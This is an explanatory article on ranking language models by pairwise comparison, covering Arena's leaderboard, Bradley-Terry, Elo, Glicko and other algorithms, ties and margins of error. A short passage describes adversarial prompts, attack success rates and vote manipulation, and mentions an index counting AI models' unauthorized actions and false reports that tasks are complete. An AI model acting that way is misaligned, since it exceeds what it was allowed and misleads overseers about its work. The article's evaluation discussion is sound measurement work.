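# Ranking language models by pairwise comparison under standard and adversarial conditions

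## What a pairwise ranking of language models is

A pairwise ranking of language models orders them by the results of many contests between two models at a time. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. In each contest, two models answer the same prompt, and a judge compares their outputs by some standard, such as which is better or which is more harmful. A statistical procedure then combines thousands or millions of these verdicts into one score per model. The best-known pairwise ranking is the public leaderboard of Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena.

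Suppose a visitor to Arena types "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon seems to change shape." Two answers appear side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. Model A's answer suggests holding up a ball in a dark room with one lamp and turning on the spot, so that the child sees the lit part grow and shrink. Model B's answer is longer and more charming, but it wrongly attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses. The visitor votes for A, and Arena reveals the names of the two models only after the vote.

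That vote is one comparison, in which one judge decides which of two outputs better meets a stated criterion or declares a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The platform chooses the two models and hides their names so that nobody can vote on reputation. Visitors can also compare named models, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking.

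### From prompts to an order

Every pairwise ranking of language models follows the same steps. Users write the prompts, as on Arena, or an evaluator draws up a list. The models respond to each prompt, and a judge, either a person or another language model (an LLM judge), compares two outputs on a given criterion and gives a verdict. A ranking algorithm converts these comparisons into scores, and sorting the models by score gives the ranking.

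A change at any step can change the result even if the models stay the same. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with prompts in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper in which the site's founders describe their method. They had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker model from Meta, on 30-prompt samples from different topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. An evaluator who used only the film prompts would have concluded that the two models were nearly equal.

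A ranking depends just as much on the criterion used to compare outputs. Arena's voters pick the answer they prefer, so its leaderboard ranks models by preference. A harmfulness ranking comes from judging which of two outputs is more harmful, and it can put the same models in a different order.

A tie is a verdict that neither output meets the criterion better, as when two models translate a sentence equally well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of votes on pairs of models, records a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. Other designs also record how strong a preference is, such as a voting tool from NVIDIA that lets people mark a preference as strong or mild.

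The comparisons also form a network, called the comparison graph, in which each model is a node and a link joins any two models that a judge has compared. If A has been compared with B, and B with C, the algorithm can place A relative to C without a direct comparison. If A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, no data connect the two pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a single overall ranking requires a connected graph.

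### Why evaluators compare instead of scoring

Many tests can score a language model without comparing it with another, because its answers can be checked against a key or, for code, by running test cases. Open-ended requests, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no single correct answer to check against. Chiang and colleagues gave this as one reason for building their site. Another was that fixed test questions can leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. NVIDIA similarly advises users of its voting tool to ask people to vote where no correct answer exists and to use an automatic measure where one does.

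If judges marked each answer out of ten, their scores would be hard to compare because judges use such scales differently. Suppose a generous judge would give answer A nine and answer B eight, while a strict judge would give them six and five. Both prefer A, but if the generous judge sees only B and the strict judge sees only A, B wins eight to six. When each judge compares the two answers directly, the same standard applies to both. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they thought it would be difficult to set a consistent grading rubric for a large crowd of voters.

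The drawback is that a comparison yields only relative information. A vote for A records that one judge found A better than B on one prompt, not whether A was any good. The "both are bad" button recovers a little information about absolute quality, though it favours neither model. Scores have the same limit. They are usually based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. As Fang and colleagues explain, this fixes the scores only up to a constant, so adding 100 to every model's score changes none of the predicted results. If all the models on a leaderboard became more capable overnight but their chances against each other stayed the same, their scores would not change.

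No point on such a scale therefore marks where a model becomes competent or safe. This matters most when the criterion is harm, because the model ranked safest can still be unsafe to release. For example, if two models both supply dangerous instructions, the one that leaves out a few steps wins as the less harmful.

### Origins of the method

Psychologists faced the measurement problem a century ago. Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he observed that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the specimens are. If specimen A wins 55 of 100 judgments against B, the two are close in perceived excellence, and if it wins 99, they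 are far apart. Thurstone assumed that the perceived excellence of each specimen varies around a typical value in a bell-shaped curve, which let him convert the proportion of wins into a distance on a scale.

Two of Thurstone's remarks apply directly to language models. He wrote that the first requirement is to specify what the judges are to compare, and that the zero of the resulting scale is arbitrary.

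Thurstone also applied the method to moral judgment. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, several hundred students compared crimes in pairs and judged which was more serious. Thurstone acknowledged that the resulting order might be quite wrong by an objective standard. A harmfulness ranking of model outputs could be wrong in the same way, because it also measures harm as the judges see it.

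A separate line of work began in 1929, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a way of rating chess players from tournament results, with one number for each player's strength. Paired comparison then developed little for about a quarter of a century, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model, which now carries their names. It differs from Thurstone's in the curve that links score differences to chances of winning, but the two usually give very similar results.

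*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) notes that Arpad Elo's rating system, still widely used in chess, grew from the same ideas. Statisticians meanwhile extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties, which Thurstone's method had excluded.

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes on language models in April 2023. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The site first published Elo scores, the kind used to rate chess players, but Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley-Terry scores because these suit statistical estimation better. Many people still call any score of this type "Elo".

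### Arena in November 2026

Arena began as a research project and is now a company. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. The basic contest has changed little. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* still describes two anonymous models whose names appear after the vote.

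On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, about 50,000 more votes than four days earlier. These models form 90,951 possible pairs, and a model that the site has retired can never be compared directly with one added later. The leaderboard therefore relies on the comparison graph to link old models to new ones through shared opponents.

Arena also publishes each score's margin and the number of votes the score is based on. The table shows the mid-November figures and the November 22 scores for five of the leading models.

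| Model | Developer | Score, November 22 | Score and margin, mid-November | Votes, mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 |

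A third Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, stood level with Muse Wonder at 1,512 on November 22.

The margin is a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the score given the votes so far. In mid-November, Carbon's ran from 1,516 to 1,536 and Argon's from 1,517 to 1,527, so it was unclear from the votes which model was ahead. Arena expresses this as a rank spread, the best and worst places that the margins allow, which was first to third for both models. The seven-point lead is also small. On the usual Elo scale, it means that the leader would win about 51 of every 100 contests that have a winner. Close scores at the top are not new. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models of four companies were within 25 points of each other in March.

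Arena also offers a version of the leaderboard that excludes ties, which make up roughly a quarter of the votes on the leading models. In that version, Carbon's total falls from 4,273 votes to 3,309, while its score rises from 1,526 to 1,550. Excluding ties spreads the scores further apart because only the contests in which the voter saw a difference remain.

The source of the votes has also changed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since March the site has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into contests between two models. Arena began counting those votes in May. The prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about coding. The votes also introduced two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both when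 it computes the scores.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their study concentrated on helpfulness and overlooked safety. Arena's text leaderboard still ranks models by preference, but Arena has since added leaderboards that measure conduct more directly. Agent Arena, from June 2026, uses signals such as retries and users' disapproval to rank models that carry out tasks with software tools. The Alignment Index, from October, counts failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is complete.

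### Standard conditions, adversarial conditions and manipulation

Under standard conditions, models answer ordinary prompts that aren't intended to make them fail, such as the question about the Moon. Arena's text leaderboard comes close to these conditions but doesn't fully meet them, because visitors can type whatever they like. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, an automatic filter flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe.

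Under adversarial conditions, evaluators measure a model's failures by writing prompts to provoke harmful or faulty output. They might ask for something the model should refuse, in wording designed to get an answer anyway. A model that does well on ordinary prompts may do badly on these.

Manipulating the ranking means trying to influence the votes, the judge or the selection of results. Someone who repeatedly votes for one company's model regardless of the answers manipulates the ranking, even if every prompt is harmless. An adversarial prompt challenges the model and can reveal a real weakness, whereas successful manipulation changes the order although no model has become better or worse. The two can occur together, for instance when a developer tampers with the judge in a test of harmful prompts. A model that fails adversarial prompts needs better training or safeguards. Fixing a manipulated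 ranking requires better control over who votes and which results count.

### Attack success rate, Kendall's tau and Cohen's kappa

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that an evaluator counts as producing harmful output. If 30 of 200 attempts do, the rate is 15%. Unlike a pairwise comparison, it measures each model separately. The rate depends on which attempts the evaluator made and what counted as harmful, so rates from different tests may not be comparable.

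Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. It is the number of pairs of models on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. If four models finish in the order A, B, C, D on ordinary prompts and A, C, B, D on adversarial ones, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

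Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. It is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two judges agree on 80 of 100 comparisons, and chance alone would have produced 50 agreements, kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.6. The correction is largest when one verdict is very common. Two judges who each independently call a random 90% of outputs harmless would agree about 82% of the time, but their kappa would be close to zero.

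## How the algorithms turn comparisons into scores

A ranking algorithm starts from a tally of how often each model beat each of the others. Suppose judges compare each pair of three models ten times, with no ties. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 6–4. Most people would rank the models A, B, C. Six common algorithms express that order as scores in different ways, but one of them, Elo, can rank the models differently if it processes the 30 results in some sequences.

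Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, build the tally from mathematics problems with known answers instead of a judge's preferences. A model wins a comparison when it solves a problem that its opponent fails, and the two tie when both succeed or both fail. The same algorithms then convert the tally into scores.

### Win rate

The simplest score is a model's win rate, which is its wins divided by its comparisons. A won 13 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 7, so their scores are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) treats this rule as a version of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method.

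The win rate counts a win over a strong opponent the same as a win over a weak one. This does little harm when every model meets every other equally often. But suppose a fourth model, D, meets only C and wins 13 of 20 comparisons. D's win rate is 0.65, the same as A's, although half of A's comparisons were against the stronger B. Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Negahban and colleagues in which only some pairs met, the win rate's error stayed above zero however many comparisons each pair had.

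### Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model takes the strength of opponents into account by estimating all the scores together. It gives each model i a score sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A second form of the same formula, useful for calculation, gives each model a strength πᵢ = e^sᵢ. Model i then beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

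For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each of the 30 results. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, which is how probable the whole set of results would be if the scores were right. The algorithm looks for the scores that make the likelihood as large as possible. In practice it maximizes the logarithm of the likelihood,

Σ wᵢⱼ log P(i beats j),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times that i beat j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. This function has a single peak, so a computer that keeps climbing will reach the right answer.

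The likelihood is highest when the scores are about +0.417 for A, 0 for B and −0.417 for C. These scores make the 30 results 3.4 times as probable as equal scores would.

At the peak, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which provides a check on the solution. The scores give A a 60.3% chance of beating B and a 69.7% chance of beating C, so over ten comparisons with each, A's expected wins are 6.03 + 6.97 = 13, the same as its actual number.

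Zermelo's original method, which Fang and colleagues describe, uses the same condition. It updates each model's strength by dividing the model's wins by the sum of nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) over its opponents, where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. If every strength starts at 1, the first round gives 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. Repeating the calculation and rescaling after each round brings the strengths to 1.52, 1.00 and 0.66. The scores are the logarithms of these strengths.

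The Bradley-Terry model matches each model's total wins, but it doesn't match the results of each pair.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first model | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 60% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| A against C | 60% | 70% |

The model predicts that A beats C about 70% of the time, although A won 60% of their comparisons. The two figures differ because A's score lead over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. To reproduce both 70% results exactly, the model would have to predict that A beats C 84% of the time. The scores of ±0.417 are a compromise between that 84% and the observed 60%.

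The algorithm gives the same scores for these results as for a more orderly set in which A beats B 6–4, B beats C 6–4 and A beats C 7–3, because the totals are again 13, 10 and 7 wins. Bradley-Terry loses this detail because it is so simple. It describes all 90,951 pairs on Arena's November leaderboard with 426 independent numbers, one fewer than the number of models. A large mismatch between the scores and the pairwise results can be a sign of inconsistent behaviour.

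Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the algorithm also needs a rule for where to put zero, though the choice doesn't change the ranking. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) makes the scores add up to zero, as in the example. Chiang and colleagues instead fix the score of one model.

The unit is also a convention. Leaderboards usually multiply the scores by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, to express them in Elo points, and then add a constant. On this scale, neighbours are about 72 points apart, so if B scores 1,000, A scores about 1,072 and C about 928.

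The fourth model, D, shows how the algorithm adjusts for opponents' strength. D's 13–7 record against C implies a lead of ln(13/7), or 0.619, over C. That puts D at +0.20, about halfway between A and B, even though its win rate equals A's. D has never been compared with A or B, so its place depends entirely on C's, and any error in C's score shifts D's by the same amount.

A connected comparison graph is necessary for such indirect placements, but it isn't sufficient to give every model a finite score. Suppose A had won all 20 of its comparisons. A higher score for A would always make those results more probable, so its score would grow without limit. For every score to be finite, however the models are divided into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten one in the other group. Fang and colleagues cite this condition, which Ford proved in 1957. An unbeaten new model on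 a leaderboard violates it.

The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for extreme scores. An unbeaten model then gets a high but finite score. That score depends partly on the size of the penalty, which the evaluator has to choose.

### Elo

Elo updates the scores after every result instead of fitting all the results at once. Before a comparison between i and j, the algorithm calculates i's expected score from the current ratings:

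Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in Elo points. The actual score Sᵢ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The new rating is

rᵢ + K(Sᵢ − Eᵢ),

and j's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The step size K sets how far one result can move a rating. An expected win moves it little, and an upset moves it a lot.

Suppose all three models start at 1,000 and K is 32, a value that *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes as common in earlier research on language models. If A beats B in the first comparison, A rises by 16 points to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A second win adds only 14.5 points because A is now expected to win. After seven straight wins, A is at 1,086 and B is at 914. If B then wins the remaining three comparisons, A loses between 20 and 23 points each time, finishing at 1,022 while B finishes at 978.

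A won 70% of these comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 147 points. The Elo gap is only 43 points because A's losses came last.

The remaining 20 results show how much the order matters. Within each pair, all the wins of the model with more wins come first, followed by its losses. One sequence starts with the A–B comparisons, then B–C, then A–C. Another starts with B–C, then A–B, then A–C. Both sequences contain the same 30 results.

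| Sequence, K = 32 | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, then B–C, then A–C | 1,004 | 1,006 | 989 | B, A, C |
| B–C, then A–B, then A–C | 1,011 | 994 | 996 | A, C, B |

B ranks first after the first sequence, where its most recent results are its 7–3 win over C, and last after the second, where they are its 3–7 defeat by A. Recent results count for more because each update partly overwrites the effect of earlier ones. Win rate and Bradley-Terry scores would be the same for both sequences because neither depends on the order of the results.

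A smaller K makes the ratings more stable but keeps them close to their starting values. With K set at 4, both sequences now rank A first, B second and C third, with ratings of about 1,010, 1,000 and 990. The gaps are only about 10 points, compared with the 72 that Bradley-Terry gives, because thirty comparisons aren't enough for such small steps to move the ratings far enough apart.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, explain how Elo is related to the Bradley-Terry model. For a single result, the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is proportional to Sᵢ − Eᵢ, the difference between the actual and the expected score. Each Elo update is therefore one step uphill, based on one comparison that the algorithm never revisits. A Bradley-Terry fit adds up the slopes for all the comparisons and keeps adjusting the scores until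 the total is zero.

Reducing the influence of old results makes sense for chess players and football teams, whose ability changes with training, age and fatigue. A language model's ability does not change while its weights stay the same, so the algorithm discards useful evidence without any benefit.

Evaluators can remove the effect of any one sequence by shuffling the results many times and averaging the ratings. However, Daynauth and colleagues found that two runs of 10,000 shuffles each could still rank two models in opposite orders.

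The number 400 in the formula is arbitrary. According to Szczecinski and Djebbi, the world chess federation uses 400, while FIFA, football's world governing body, uses 600. A 72-point gap on the chess scale means the same chance of winning as a 108-point gap on FIFA's.

### Glicko

Elo uses the same K for a model with five comparisons as for one with 50,000. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed in the 1990s, gives each model both a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which measures how uncertain the rating is. When the RD is high, each result changes the rating more. The RD falls as results accumulate, so later results change the rating less.

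Glicko processes results in batches called rating periods. It first discounts results against opponents whose own ratings are uncertain. The discount factor is

g(RD) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD²/π²), where q = ln 10 / 400 and π is the circle constant.

Glicko calculates the expected score as Elo does, except that it first multiplies the rating difference by a factor that shrinks as the opponent's rating deviation (RD) grows. The factor is 0.99 for an opponent with an RD of 50 and 0.67 for a newcomer with the usual starting RD of 350. A 200-point lead over a newcomer therefore counts as a lead of 134 points.

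The next step measures how much information the batch contains:

1/d² = q² Σ g(RDⱼ)² Eᵢⱼ(1 − Eᵢⱼ).

The sum runs over all of model i's comparisons in the period. Each one adds most when its outcome was hard to predict, because Eᵢⱼ(1 − Eᵢⱼ) is largest at 50%. The new deviation and rating are

RD′ = 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²)

r′ = r + q / (1/RD² + 1/d²) × Σ g(RDⱼ)(Sᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ).

The rating formula resembles Elo's, but it replaces the fixed K with a step size that shrinks as information about a player accumulates. When one newcomer beats another in a period with no other results, the winner gains 162 points. If both players instead have equal ratings and an RD of 110, the winner gains about 30.

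If the three models start at 1,500 with an RD of 350, and all 30 results fall in one period, Glicko gives them ratings of 1,640, 1,500 and 1,360, and each RD falls to 110. As a rough 95% range, A's rating is within about 216 points of 1,640, so the ratings are still very uncertain after 30 comparisons. The RD is the same for all three models because it depends on how many comparisons a model had, how predictable they were and how certain its opponents' ratings were, not on who won.

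The 140-point gaps are almost twice those of Bradley-Terry. Glicko compares every result in the period with the ratings at the start, when all three models were level, so it doesn't account for the fact that the ratings of B and C also change by the end.

Dividing the same results into several periods would give different ratings, and their order would matter, as order does for Elo. A continuous stream of votes has no natural periods like the tournaments in chess. Hariri and colleagues treat each attempt at a problem as its own period. The evaluator must also choose the starting RD and decide whether to raise each model's RD between periods. That increase makes sense for a chess player who hasn't competed for a year, but less so for an unchanged language model.

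### Rank Centrality

Negahban and colleagues designed Rank Centrality around a random walk on the comparison graph. At each step, the walk either stays on the current model or moves to another, and it is more likely to move to a model that often beats the current one. Over many steps, the walk spends most of its time on the strongest models. Each model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it.

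The rule for a move from i to j is

Pᵢⱼ = (share of comparisons that j won against i) / d_max,

where d_max is the largest number of opponents that any model has. With the remaining probability, the marker stays where it is.

In the example, every model has two opponents, so d_max is 2. From A, the marker moves to B with probability 0.3/2 = 0.15 and to C with probability 0.4/2 = 0.20, and stays on A with probability 0.65. The table gives all the probabilities.

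| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Here the marker's chance of staying on a model equals that model's win rate. The final scores differ from the win rates because they also depend on which models the marker comes from. A win over a strong model raises a model's score more, because the marker visits strong models more often and so has more chances to move from them to the winner.

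The scores are the shares of time that no longer change from one step to the next. For A, the flow out must equal the flow in:

0.35 × A = 0.35 × B + 0.30 × C.

This, together with the equation for B and the requirement that the shares add up to 1, gives 0.484 for A, 0.298 for B and 0.218 for C.

The Bradley-Terry strengths, as shares of their total, are 0.478, 0.315 and 0.207. The two methods agree exactly only when the results follow the Bradley-Terry formula and each pair has infinitely many comparisons. In that case, if each model's share of time is proportional to its strength, the flows from i to j and from j to i are both proportional to πᵢ × πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), so they cancel.

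This balance depends on dividing by the same number, d_max, for every model. If the rule instead divided by each model's own number of opponents, a model with twice as many opponents as another of equal strength would receive twice the score.

The results in the example don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so a difference remains. Fang and colleagues explain that Rank Centrality is the first round of a longer procedure that converges to the Bradley-Terry solution. Each further round divides the flow between two models by the sum of their latest scores and solves the equations again. For A, B and C, the second round already gives 0.480, 0.314 and 0.206.

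Rank Centrality has the same problem as Bradley-Terry with unbeaten models. If model A never loses, the marker can reach A but never leave it, so A ends up with a score of 1 and every other model with 0.

Models with few comparisons can also get absurd ranks. When Negahban and colleagues ranked NASCAR drivers by their 2002 season results, the basic algorithm's top two drivers had each entered only one race. Negahban and colleagues suggest adding a constant to both sides of each pair's record. With a constant of 1, a model that has won its only comparison against an opponent counts as having won two out of three. The marker can then leave every model, and a single lucky result carries less weight.

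Daynauth and colleagues test another random walk, which picks a comparison at random and moves the marker to the winner with a fixed probability, set at 0.8. On the three-model example, this rule gives scores of 0.420, 0.321 and 0.260. The order is the same, but the scores are closer together because the marker moves to the loser 20% of the time. The spread of the scores therefore depends on the chosen probability as well as the comparison results.

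### HodgeRank

HodgeRank turns the problem into one of fitting a line of scores to measured gaps. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, first convert each pair's results into a number Yᵢⱼ that states how far i is ahead of j. The algorithm then chooses the scores that minimize

Σ nᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)².

For each pair, the expression in brackets is the difference between the gap in scores and the measured gap. Pairs with more comparisons carry more weight. This is least squares, the method for fitting the best straight line through a set of points, and a computer can solve it without repeated guesses.

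One choice for Yᵢⱼ is the log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. A's lead over B is ln(7/3) = 0.847, B's lead over C is also 0.847, and A's lead over C is ln(6/4) = 0.405. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a model's score is the sum of its leads divided by the number of models. A gets (0.847 + 0.405)/3 = 0.418, B gets 0 and C gets −0.418. A's score is almost the same as its Bradley-Terry score of 0.417 because both methods use log-odds, although they measure the misfit differently.

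When one model wins every comparison against another, say 10–0, the log-odds are infinite, so HodgeRank needs an adjustment, such as adding half a win to each side. Bradley-Terry can still produce finite scores as long as the winner loses to a third model.

Another option is to use the difference between the two models' shares of wins, which is always finite. The measured leads are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the scores are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. These scores are the win rates with the average subtracted and the gaps widened by a third. Unlike the win rate, this method works when some pairs have never been compared, because it fits their scores using results against shared opponents.

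As with Bradley-Terry, only the differences between scores matter, and the comparison graph must be connected. HodgeRank also computes how much of the measured gaps the scores do not reproduce, which Jiang and colleagues use to check whether any single ranking suits the data.

The next table expresses the results for the three models in Elo points, relative to B.

| Algorithm | A | C |
|---|---|---|
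| Bradley-Terry | +72 | −72 |
| HodgeRank on log-odds | +73 | −73 |
| Rank Centrality | +85 | −54 |
| Glicko, one rating period | +140 | −140 |
| Elo, K = 32, A–B first | −2 | −17 |
| Elo, K = 32, B–C first | +17 | +2 |

The differences among the first four rows affect only the distances between scores, so a 100-point gap from one algorithm may not mean the same as a 100-point gap from another, even when both use the Elo scale. The order changes only in the Elo rows.

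### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties. The most common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Ameli and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena took this approach. Elo and Glicko do the same by setting the actual score to 0.5, and win rate, Rank Centrality and HodgeRank can also use half-wins.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model makes very different records equivalent. Suppose A beats B five times, loses once and ties four times. With half-wins, this becomes 7–3, the same as seven wins and three losses without ties. For this pair alone, that gives a gap of 147 Elo points. Dropping the ties leaves a 5–1 record and a gap of 280 points. The log-odds formula of Jiang and colleagues counts a tie as a full success for both models, which gives 9–5 and a gap of 102 points. The largest of these gaps is almost three times the smallest, although all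 three come from the same verdicts.

Roger Davidson's extension of Bradley-Terry, from 1970, gives ties a probability of their own. It adds one parameter, ν, which sets how common ties are:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

If ν is 0, ties are impossible and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so a tie rate of 25% between equals means ν is about 0.67. Ties become rarer as the gap between two models grows. The algorithm estimates ν together with the strengths, again by maximizing the likelihood.

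In the three-model example, suppose that A–B and B–C each end with five wins, one loss and four ties for the stronger model, and A–C with four wins, two losses and four ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides again gives 7–3, 7–3 and 6–4, so the Bradley-Terry scores remain ±0.417. Davidson's model gives ±0.735, or 128 Elo points per step, with ν at about 1.5. The gaps grow because the wins and losses alone are more one-sided than the totals with half-wins, and Davidson's model doesn't count each tie as half a loss for the stronger side.

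In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) consider it more natural to model ties explicitly than to use the half-win rule. Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that the half-win rule also models ties, but implicitly. When Elo counts a draw as half a point, its updates are those of a Davidson model with ν fixed at 2. With ν at 2, two equal models would tie half the time, about twice as often as the leading models on Arena do.

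When ties count as half-wins, the expected score is higher than the chance of winning. A 72-point lead implies an expected score of 60%, but under the hidden model the chance of winning is only 36%, with a 48% chance of a tie and a 16% chance of losing (0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60). An evaluator who needs the chance of an outright win should estimate the tie rate from the data.

Davidson's model has also drawn criticism because, for a single pair, the ratio of strengths depends only on wins and losses. Five wins, one loss and four ties give the same gap as five wins, one loss and 400 ties. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) cites this objection from the statistician H. A. David and agrees that the number of ties should matter. The objection has some force for language models, because if judges can't tell two models apart in 400 of 406 comparisons, most users would call the models nearly equal.

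An older extension, by Rao and Kupper (1967), assumes instead that the judge perceives a difference in quality that varies randomly from one comparison to the next, and declares a tie if the difference falls below a threshold. If equal models tie 25% of the time, the threshold is about 89 Elo points.

Both extensions use a single tie parameter for all pairs, but some pairs of chatbots tie more often than others with a similar gap in scores. Ameli and colleagues found that both models had errors of more than 10% in reproducing the ties in Chatbot Arena's data. Giving each pair its own parameter would solve this but add thousands of parameters, many estimated from only a few votes. Ameli and colleagues instead gave each chatbot a small set of tie parameters and combined those of the two opponents. This reduced the error on ties about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses by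 a similar amount.

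## How certain a rank is

All these algorithms work from a limited sample of comparisons, and another sample would have given different scores. In the three-model example, A leads B by 72 Elo points after 30 comparisons. The 95% margin of error on that lead is about 182 points either way, so B could easily be the stronger model. Even A's 145-point lead over C is uncertain, because its margin of error is about 187 points. If the models kept winning at the same rates, an evaluator would need about 190 comparisons to show that A is better than B.

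### How many comparisons separate two models

The calculation is simplest for two models and no ties. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, treat a series of votes between two models as tosses of a biased coin. If the better model wins each comparison with probability p, its number of wins in n comparisons follows the binomial distribution, and its observed win rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of

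√(p(1 − p)/n).

After 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points. A model with a true win rate of 52% would finish behind its opponent in about 31% of such tests. A model with a true win rate of 60% would finish behind in only about 2%.

Suppose an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equal models, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of comparisons needed is then about

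n = ((0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

| True win rate of the better model | Lead in Elo points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |

If one model's lead over another is halved, an evaluator needs roughly four times as many votes to rank the two with the same confidence. If a quarter of the votes are ties and the evaluator drops them, the number of votes to collect rises by a third.

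The last row matches the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on November 22. A Bradley-Terry fit can estimate that gap from fewer direct contests between the two, because it also uses their results against shared opponents. But Carbon had only 4,273 votes against all opponents in mid-November, too few to confirm a lead of that size.

### Confidence intervals and sets of possible ranks

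The bootstrap is a common way to find a margin of error for every model at once. The evaluator draws votes at random from the real ones until the new sample is as large as the original. Each vote can be drawn more than once, so some repeat and others are left out. The evaluator then recomputes the scores from this sample. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's scores forms its 95% confidence interval.

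Chatbot Arena's founders also used these intervals to assign ranks. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule, under which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Among the five leading models in the mid-November table, Carbon, Argon and Muse Wonder are joint first. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both rank third, because only the intervals for Carbon and Argon lie entirely above theirs.

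The rule is cautious for any single pair. The intervals of Carbon and Muse Wonder overlap by one point, so the two count as tied. But Carbon led by 15 points, and if the two models' errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, so a direct test would have ranked Carbon higher.

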